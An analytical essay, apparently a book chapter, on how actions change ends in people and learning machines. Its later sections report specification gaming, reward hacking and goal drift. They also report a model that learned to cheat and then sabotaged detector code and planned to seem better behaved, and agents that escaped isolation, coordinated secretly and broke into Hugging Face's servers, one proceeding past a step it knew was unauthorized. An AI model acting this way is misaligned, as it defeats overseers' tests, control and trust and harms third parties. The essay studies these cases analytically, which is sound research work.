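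He adds several qualifications. Those who cause the harm seldom suffer all of it themselves, so regulators or courts have to force them to act. A repair may cause new harm, and repairing global harm requires agreement between states. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, illustrate these difficulties. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them because they destroy ozone. Some of the main substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

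Leaded petrol is a less encouraging case. Public health scientists warned against it in 1925, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021, and ignorance cannot explain most of that delay. Mokyr believes that technical repair has worked more often than not, but he offers no count of successes and failures.

His argument also does not answer Ellul's and Winner's main complaint. Switching to unleaded petrol solved the lead problem but left people as dependent on cars as before. For this reason Winner paid little attention to side effects, and regarded complaints about them as little more than an excuse to add another layer of technique. Mokyr asks whether people end up better off, while Winner asks whether they still decide what their technology is for, and a society could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

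### A machine that selects its own steps

The BASF managers chose to make petrol from coal, and Tomlinson chose to write a mail program. Because people made the decisions at every step in such histories, each side can explain them in its own way. Ellul would say that efficiency determined the managers' choice, and Pinch and Bijker would look for the interests behind it. Historians cannot test either explanation by observing what different managers would have done in the 1920s.

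An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own steps towards a set task without a person approving each one. Samuel's program did this within the rules of checkers, where the possible moves were known. Suppose a firm tells a program to reduce late deliveries and gives it access to orders, emails and accounts. The program might reschedule the lorries or cancel the orders most likely to be late. Either would reduce late deliveries, and the firm may not have thought of both.

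In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) argues that artificial agents can combine three properties that only the people in a technical system used to have. They can change their behaviour without human intervention, exchange signals with their surroundings, and therefore adapt to what they encounter. Such a system's behaviour depends on its history in use as well as its design. The ARPANET also changed in use, but people made the changes.

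Researchers can therefore use machines to test claims that Ellul and Winner, who wrote about societies, could only argue for. They can give copies of one system the same task a thousand times, alter a single condition and record every step, as experiments on learning systems now do. If Wiener is right, supervisors will often be too late to stop a harmful step. If reverse adaptation applies to machines, a machine will come to pursue something other than its task because of the means available to it. If the delivery program cancels orders only when it has access to the accounts, a change in what managers want cannot explain the difference. The fault may still lie in the instruction, since the firm asked for fewer late deliveries and cancelling orders achieved that.

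## Does acting change what people want?

It is hard to find out whether acting changes what people want, because researchers cannot repeatedly restart a person with one condition altered, as they can a delivery program. A commuter who switches from her car to the train may have learned that the train is quicker, or the fare may have fallen. In either case her end is still to get to work, and only her beliefs or the prices she faces have changed. She has a new end if she now takes a slower, more expensive train because she has come to love the view.

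A choice may also reveal a want that was there all along. In 1956 the American psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked for new ratings. The women now liked the chosen appliance more than before and the rejected one less. For half a century psychologists took such results as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the second rating would tend to agree with the choice even if the woman's liking never changed, because a rating measures liking only roughly and the choice gives further information about it. They found a similar shift among people who rated the items twice and only then chose. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that allowed for this problem and still found a moderate effect. So choosing does seem to change liking, though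 the early studies probably overstated how much. But liking an appliance a little more isn't the same as acquiring a new purpose.

### When a means becomes an end

Many psychologists of the 1930s traced adult motives to a few inborn drives. William McDougall thought that a philanthropist, a mother and a collector of ornaments were all driven by the parental instinct. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, objected that adults pursue far too many different things for any such list to explain. He held that an adult's motive grows out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it, so the link between them is "historical, not functional". A man who first went to sea to earn a living, for example, may crave the sea years later, when he is a rich banker.

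This is close to Wundt's law, but Allport does not present it as a development of Wundt's work, and the article mentions Wundt only for his definition of psychology. Allport starts from the American psychologist Robert Woodworth's 1918 argument that the means to an end can become interesting in themselves. Allport studied in Germany in the 1920s, so he may well have known Wundt's law.

The two ideas also differ slightly, in that Allport describes intended means that become ends, while Wundt describes unintended effects that become ends. The sailor fits both, because he meant to go to sea but did not intend to come to love it.

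Much of Allport's evidence concerns behaviour that outlasts its cause. In one experiment, a researcher painted rats' ears with collodion, an irritating liquid that dries to a film, and the rats scratched. After a month the ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching much more than usual. This is good evidence of habit, but it doesn't establish that the rats wanted to scratch. According to the publisher McGraw Hill, Allport recognized two levels of functional autonomy. One covers behaviour that merely continues without reinforcement. The other covers interests that belong to a person's sense of self, and only these are clearly ends.

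Allport's examples of interests come mostly from everyday life. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. Allport also cites studies in which people tended to like what they were good at, but the results could equally mean that people practise what they already like. His most persuasive example is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the law and her neighbours. Years later the grown child is a disgrace and a drain on her money, and the neighbours criticize her for indulging him, yet she stands by him. Her old motives would now lead her to abandon him, so they cannot explain why she stays. But Allport presents her as a familiar type and does not describe an actual case.

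McDougall had already raised a good objection to Woodworth. If practising a skill turned it into a motive, the best-practised skills should be the strongest motives, and people would walk and get dressed for the pleasure of it. Allport replied that only skills people are still learning become motives. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver usually drives to get somewhere. Art, science and love can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them.

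This implies that interest should fade with mastery, which Wundt's law does not predict. The prediction is only partly right, since many people enjoy knitting a pattern they have known for forty years, and Allport admitted in a footnote that some people like walking or talking for its own sake.

### Rewards for drawing

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment in 1973 on the opposite change, in which something people already enjoy becomes a means. They watched children aged three to five at a nursery school on the Stanford University campus and chose those who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Each child then drew for a few minutes in a separate room. The researchers promised some children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon before they started, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. The final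 analysis covered 51 children.

One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded who used them. Children who had drawn to get the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for children who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received the certificate as a surprise.

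All three groups had drawn, and two had received the same reward. Only the reason for drawing differed, so the reason made the difference. Wundt's formula doesn't account for this, because it concerns an action's effects and not the motive behind it.

Incentives do not easily explain the result, since nobody was offering the children certificates in the classroom. Beliefs may explain it. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett suggested that people partly infer their own motives from their circumstances, so a child who had drawn for a certificate might conclude that drawing is something one does for certificates. But a child who believes this and leaves the pens alone also wants to draw less than before, so it is hard to separate a belief about one's own motives from the end itself. The most natural reading is that an old end became weaker, which is one of the two changes Wundt's law allows.

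Psychologists then argued for decades about how general the effect was. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce people's interest in a task. The one exception they found was a reward that people expected and received simply for taking part. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found more harm. They measured interest by how long people continued with an activity once they were free to stop. The table gives their results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from each other. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

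| Reward | Change in time freely spent on the activity |
|---|---|
| Expected reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| Expected reward for finishing | −0.36 |
| Expected reward for doing well | −0.28 |
| Unexpected reward | About 0 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

Much of the disagreement came from how each side sorted the experiments. Cameron and Pierce had averaged dull tasks with interesting ones. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that a reward cannot destroy interest in a task that nobody enjoyed. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two kinds of task in a 2001 reply. They too found that expected rewards reduced people's interest in enjoyable tasks when the rewards had little to do with how well people performed. They still denied that rewards for good performance do harm.

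Deci and his colleagues were right to separate interesting tasks from dull ones, and rewards do reduce interest in some cases. Cameron and Pierce were also right that "rewards destroy interest" is too broad a claim. Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) similarly limit the harm to cases where the person is already interested and the reward is conspicuous, depends on doing the activity, and isn't needed to get the person to do it.

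When interest is low at the start, payment can have the opposite effect. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid American students to visit a gym several times in a month, and reported in 2009 that these students still went more often than others after the payments stopped. The whole increase came from students who had not been regular visitors. Allport would have expected this result, but the students' ends may not have changed. Exercise gets easier as people get fitter, and some students may have found that they had been wrong to dread the gym. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy ran a similar experiment and found that the extra visits died out over the winter holiday, which suggests that few of the students had come to love exercise.

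### The day-care fine

Gneezy had earlier studied payments that people make rather than receive. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when a parent was late a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (under three dollars) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The weekly counts of late parents had these averages:

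| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine in force | Weeks 9–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups increased after six childcare centres began fining parents for them. Each centre had about 34 children, so late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 per cent of the total to 11 per cent. This perverse effect continued after the fine was removed. Some people would say that the fine destroyed the parents' wish to be considerate, which would be a change of ends.

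Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations, and the simplest involves only beliefs. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so parents might have avoided being late too often for fear that the owner would eventually expel their child. They inferred from the fine that this owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they had to expect. They tested this over the next few weeks by coming late more often, and nothing worse happened. When the owner withdrew the fine, they still knew that she was mild. On this account, the parents had wanted a more flexible afternoon all along.

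Social norms offer another explanation. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not exploit, then felt free to buy as much as they liked once it had a price. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They doubt that parents merely needed more time to readjust, because the original rise in lateness took only two or three weeks.

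They also suggest that lateness may sustain itself. If one parent is already late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent causes her almost no extra trouble.

Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot show whether parents' beliefs or norms changed. The explanation based on beliefs needs fewer assumptions, because parents would still remember what they had learned about the owner after she removed the fine. Even the explanation based on norms does not require new ends, since a parent may care about the teacher as much as before but think that, since the fine, lateness no longer imposes on her. One could test this by following families who moved to a new centre. Parents who were punctual there would have changed only their opinion of the old centre, while those who were still late and no longer minded keeping a teacher waiting would probably have come to care less.

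The finding may not be general either. In an online survey, people who imagined being the parents said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits when it ended. These answers are weaker evidence than what parents in Haifa did, but ten centres in one part of one city are also a small sample. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, ask whether charges for plastic bags might likewise increase their use, but in England large shops handed out over 80 per cent fewer bags after a five-pence charge began in 2015.

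### Attachment to GPT-4o

In a recent case, the ends of both a product's users and its makers changed. In May 2024 the American company OpenAI added GPT-4o, a language model (a learning system that replies to text with text), to its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company released an update on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised even foolish or dangerous plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

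OpenAI said in early May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company released it.

The flattery was a side effect of the developers' attempt to please users. Users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down were only rating answers, not trying to produce a flatterer. All this could have happened without anyone's ends changing. OpenAI then promised to treat flattery as a possible reason to block a release. That gave its developers a new motive, although this motive probably served the old end of making a chatbot that people find useful.

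Many people had been using GPT-4o for almost a year, and some had become attached to it. Suppose a man starts using it for job applications. One of its replies includes a question about how his interview went, he answers, and soon he is talking to it every evening. These conversations comfort him, which he did not intend when he asked for help with a letter, and that comfort is now why he opens the program. This matches the first half of Wundt's process, and perhaps the second, depending on whether he has a new end. If he always wanted company and has found a new source of it, his end has not changed. But he has a new end if he now wants to talk to GPT-4o in particular and would not accept an equally friendly substitute.

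OpenAI unintentionally tested this on 7 August 2025, when it launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 did better on most of the usual tests of ability, so people who only wanted good answers had little reason to object. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Others complained that GPT-5 wrote stiffly or spoiled a routine they had built around the old model. Those complaints were about losing a good tool and are not evidence of new ends. The protesters were also self-selected, so the protest can't be used to estimate how many users were attached to GPT-4o.

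Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people seemed more strongly attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake. The company also made GPT-5 warmer in tone. Its managers were now planning around an attachment that nobody at OpenAI had set out to create. The attachment had given them a new motive, but outsiders can't tell whether they cared about the users' distress for its own sake or wanted to keep them as subscribers.

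In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and some users protested again. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even this was many people. The percentage also understates how many users remained attached to the model, because only paying subscribers had been able to choose it since August. Even so, most people who had used GPT-4o every day seem to have accepted a replacement, so for them it had remained a means.

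### Trials of chatbot use

The people who became attached to GPT-4o may have been unusual before they used it. To find out whether using a chatbot causes attachment, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds of use. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known trial of this sort in March 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and her colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke to either a more expressive or a less expressive voice. Some had personal conversations, some discussed impersonal subjects, and some talked about whatever they liked.

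The differences between these groups were mostly small. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. The amount of use mattered more. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and saw less of other people.

Journalists gave that last finding the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence of a cause. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked for longer. They averaged only a little over five minutes a day. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare chatbot use with none.

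Mohit Chandra and his colleagues included such a comparison in a smaller five-week study of 149 people, also published in 2025. One group used a chatbot for social and emotional conversation, and the other carried on as usual. Among the chatbot users, attachment to the chatbot rose by about 33 percentage points, and motivation to use it for entertainment rose by about 23. This is closer to evidence of a new motive, since these people started using the chatbot because researchers asked them to and later had a reason of their own. But the participants knew what the study was about, which may have influenced their answers.

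Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues reported stronger evidence in late 2025, from trials with 3,532 people. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. Over a month of use, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but they showed more signs of attachment to them and a stronger intention to seek such company in future. A moderately relationship-seeking model produced more attachment than an extreme one. Users' mental health and social lives did not measurably improve.

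Participants' wish to keep using the chatbots grew while their enjoyment fell, so they had not merely discovered that chatbots were pleasant. Price cannot explain this either. Some of them may have come to believe that the chatbot was good for them, but the most direct explanation is that repeated use changed what they wanted. The evidence is largely self-reported and covers only a month.

Flattery may encourage this kind of attachment. In experiments published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and her colleagues studied about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. When the chatbot took their side, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Each person probably began by wanting advice about a quarrel. Some left with less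 desire to end it, a change of purpose that neither they nor the chatbot's makers need have intended. Their desire may also have changed because their beliefs did, since few people want to apologize when they think they did nothing wrong.

### Intentions formed with a tool

In all these cases a person has an end, acts on it, and may then acquire another. This order does not hold when a program helps to form the intention while the person is still acting. In *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) call such cases "midtended", between "intended" and "extended". They develop an idea that Barandiaran and Almendros introduced in 2024. Their opening example is a conversation at a conference, in which a speaker calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but cannot find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse",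 and the speaker accepts it as what he meant.

In Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's definition, midtended cognition occurs when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. If a woman's software completes her sentences as she types a letter of complaint, and she accepts some of the endings and changes others, the letter is midtended. If she instead asks ChatGPT for the letter and receives it whole, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this conversation, because she and the system have only exchanged finished pieces. Most of what attached users did with GPT-4o was conversation in this sense, so midtended cognition does not explain their attachment.

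It can be hard to tell whether an end has changed. Suppose the woman wanted to complain about a late parcel, and the software suggests "and I would like a full refund". She may have wanted a refund already, in which case the suggestion only saved her some typing. Or she may have wanted only an apology until she saw the sentence. She may not know which, because she was still making up her mind when the suggestion appeared. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo allow that a person may adopt a suggestion because it predicts what she was about to write, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that she would have written something worse.

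In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media are good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side or the other. Those people were more likely to argue for the side their assistant favoured, and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The assistant did more than supply words for opinions people already held, since its two versions pushed their users in different directions. But the study measured opinions, not ends, and nobody has yet shown as clearly that people who write with such an assistant go on to pursue different purposes.

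### How predictable are the changes?

The drawing experiment and the later trials with chatbots give reasonable evidence that acting can change what people want. Researchers can sometimes predict, for groups, whether a desire will grow or shrink. Paying people for something they already enjoy will probably weaken their interest in it, while paying them to try something they have avoided may start a habit. People tend to become attached to something that responds warmly when they have regular contact with it, up to the point where the warmth becomes excessive.

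Predictions for individuals are much less accurate. The largest negative effect in the table of rewards is 0.40 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if we pick at random one person who received the reward and one who did not, the unrewarded person will spend longer on the activity about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the reward had no effect. The MIT trial also helps only modestly. People who already tended to form strong attachments were more likely to end up lonely, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to depend on it, but we can't tell from either fact who will come to talk to it every evening.

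Researchers also know beforehand which want they will measure, whether for felt-tip pens or for a chatbot's company. Wundt was interested in ends that nobody had thought of measuring, such as the allotment holder's wish to join the committee. An experimenter who had paid the man to grow vegetables could have counted his hours of digging before and after, but would have missed that wish.

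## Do learning machines acquire ends nobody gave them?

Researchers can rerun a learning machine, so they can show that its behaviour has changed, and why, much more easily than they could with a person. Showing that the machine has acquired a new end is still hard, because it can surprise its designers in several ways while pursuing exactly the objective they gave it.

### A coding agent and ten tests

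In this field, an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and take many steps on a task. Suppose a firm tells a coding agent to make a program pass ten tests, each checking the program's answer to one input. The agent might repair the program properly but leave so many old copies on a shared disk that an employee cannot save her work. The full disk is a side effect, and the agent's aim has not changed.

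The agent might instead write a program that recognizes the ten inputs and prints the ten expected answers, which would pass every test but be useless for an eleventh input. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking when a system learns it in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

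Suppose that in every training task the latest change to the program had caused the fault. A system could score perfectly by learning to undo the latest change. If it were then given a program with a fault that was years old, it would skilfully remove the feature the firm added last week, and the tests would still fail. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. Lauro Langosco and his colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained system often ran past it to the end.

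The agent might also look for the password to the firm's main server, because more computing power would let it try out repairs faster. Computing power is an example of an instrumental goal, something a system seeks because it helps with almost any task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that capable systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same few things, such as resources and their own continued operation.

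Finally, the aim may drift as the agent works. If the tests run slowly, the agent may begin by making the program faster. Hours later, it is still doing that and has left two failing tests unfixed.

In specification gaming, the system pursues its original objective by means that nobody foresaw. The same is true of the agent that searches for the password, if it gives up the search once the tests pass. Goal misgeneralisation involves an aim that nobody intended, but the system already had that aim when training ended. Drift is closest to heterogenesis of ends in the strict sense, because speed began as a means and became the agent's goal. An instrumental goal would also come close if the agent kept collecting passwords that no longer helped it. One can distinguish these cases by changing the conditions so that the odd behaviour no longer serves the original task, and seeing whether the behaviour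 stops.

Training can also produce something like Wundt's cycle. When a trick raises a system's score, the training procedure makes the system more likely to use similar tricks, so an effect of the system's action changes what it pursues next. The procedure makes this change whether or not anything matters to the system, whereas a person's ends change this way only if the effect comes to matter to her.

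### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In February 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues reported that training on insecure code could make a model behave maliciously in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, about 6,000 in this case. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and his colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

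*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, notes that the effect did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational. The educational version is the more informative comparison because that code was also insecure, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. The reason for drawing made a similar difference in the nursery-school experiment with felt-tip pens.

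The most popular explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the web text that companies first train it on, and later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes how this could explain Betley's result. On this account, slipping flaws into people's code is evidence that the assistant is a malicious or sarcastic character, and fine-tuning on such replies strengthens that character in every context.

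Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this on four openly available models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Fine-tuning on harmful data had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. By adjusting single features directly, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring a misbehaving one almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the kind of text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

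On this account, the flawed code brought out a character that GPT-4o had already learned from human writing, rather than teaching it anything about enslaving people. The broad change also seems easier to learn than the narrow one. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model can learn just the narrow bad habit, but only if an added penalty discourages wider changes.

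A rival explanation is that fine-tuning merely wears away a model's earlier safety training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured both kinds of change in the same models and found that the malicious answers went with a strengthened character, not with general erosion. But this held only for low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added numbers. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's numbers, moved the model away from the malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives figures from experiments by Drake and Eberstadt that show the same dependence on method:

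| Type of fine-tuning | What the researchers did during it | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | Nothing further | 4.75% |
| Low-rank | Removed the pattern for the malicious character | 1.6% |
| Low-rank | Removed a random pattern of the same size | 4.4% |
| Full | Nothing further | About 24% |
| Full | Pushed the model away from the malicious character | About 51% |

The first three rows support the explanation, since removing a random pattern made little difference. The last two do not fit a simple version of it, in which bad behavior rises and falls with the strength of the malicious character. The character also may not be very coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* points out that the explanation does not predict how consistent it should be, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility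 that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart.

Later work has also corrected earlier claims about how stable the effect is. Some experiments had suggested that a few good examples cure a misaligned model almost at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced most of this apparent cure to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the same model, realign it and misalign it again. After a similar correction in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, good examples still reduced the misbehaviour but no longer protected the model against a further attempt to corrupt it.

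A disposition that depends on the length of the training examples is weak evidence that a model has an end. An agent with an end changes its means as conditions change, whereas a model that answers a question by recommending the enslavement of humanity has only produced a sentence. The fine-tuned model also took no action from which a new end could have developed, because the researchers supplied the flawed code and the training procedure adjusted the model to reproduce it. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that training can change a system's behaviour in large, unintended ways, which is heterogenesis of ends only in the broad sense.

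### Learning to cheat

A system that learns by trial and error acts, and its own successes shape it. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described what happened when one of their models learned to cheat by trial and error. They first trained it on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then let it practise on tasks from the company's own training that they knew were open to such cheating. One trick was to make the program quit early so that every test appeared to have passed.

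Once the model was cheating regularly, it also did worse on every measure of wider misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning that included a plan to seem better behaved than it was. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

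The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. As with Betley's educational examples, the effect of training on a behaviour depended on what it appeared to mean.

This case comes closer to the strict sense than fine-tuning on bad code does. The model cheated, cheating raised its score, and it then did harmful things that did not raise its score. Sabotaging the detector might have been a means to more cheating, but the model's score did not depend on how much it could cheat later. The result doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because MacDiarmid and his colleagues taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the study on the company's own training tasks.

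### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Neither study looked at whether an aim can change during a single task, with no further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Some of the available stocks were good for cutting emissions and the others were good for profits, so the agent could not use the same money for both.

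The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent puts 90 per cent of its budget into low-emission stocks when left alone and 65 per cent in the test, its drift score is 0.25. An agent that does at least as well as in the undisturbed run scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1. They gave a separate score for failing to sell stocks that no longer suited the goal.

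In one setting, an agent given the goal of either low emissions or profit received news stories and emails from unhappy investors that favoured the other goal, though none contained an instruction to switch. All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell considerably when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal.

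Another setting tested more directly whether a means can become an end. Arike and colleagues instructed the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and to return to reducing emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. They were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system permanently adopts an instrumental goal. GPT-4o mini, a small model, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

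The follow-up experiments suggest that this behaviour is closer to that of Allport's scratching rats than to that of his sailor, who went to sea for money and came to love the sea. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's record of profit-seeking with one in which it had replied with random text, so the record contained a habit but no goal. Agents still tended to continue the pattern, and did so more when the record was longer. A long record without such a pattern caused little drift. Arike and colleagues regard this as only suggestive evidence that the agents were copying their own past behaviour, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they were, an agent that keeps buying profitable stocks may be repeating itself without having come to value profit.

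Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, all from 2025 except GPT-4o mini. Only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 rounds. But when other models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged, many of them continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided doing so. Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly but failed to sell what the fund already held, so they were pursuing the original goal badly rather than acquiring a new one. Some of the apparent drift disappeared when the instructions stated more clearly that the agent had to use the whole budget, including money tied up in old stocks.

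Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions halfway through without telling the agent. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually continued with the old goal. The same tendency to continue a pattern can therefore lead a system to abandon the goal its designers gave it or to keep pursuing one they have withdrawn.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. In each task the agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and many of them were impossible.

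METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

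Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents chiefly wanted to understand how OpenAI was scoring them. Earlier reports had assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and in July Fortune (2026) wrote that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. Many agents had already worked out the secret codes by a shortcut, but they had concluded from a published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a code they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the codes, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions, but also describes agents that continued the attack for days because of their mistaken belief about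 the scorer.

### A new end or a means to the old one?

If the agents studied the scorer to pass the test, studying it was a means to the end they already had. Their false belief explains why they continued after they had the codes. A student who copies the answers and then tries to find out whether the examiner checks for copying still wants to pass the exam. On this reading, the incident was specification gaming on a very large scale, and Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose we give a machine would apply.

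Some of the behaviour is harder to explain this way. Wijk and colleagues found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help others to cheat. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began to gather access and information for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". One agent noted in its private reasoning that it had moved away from its original task. Agents joined the message board to get help with their own tasks. If some continued to help others when it no longer served those tasks, a means had become an end, which would be heterogenesis in the strict sense.

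There are less dramatic explanations. Recruiting agents often looked for agents with little of their working budget left, or told other agents that they had already spoiled their own chances, so the volunteers may have had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks in other settings, so an agent may have taken another agent's message as an instruction and believed it was still doing its job. One agent stopped because it recognized that the next step was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO".

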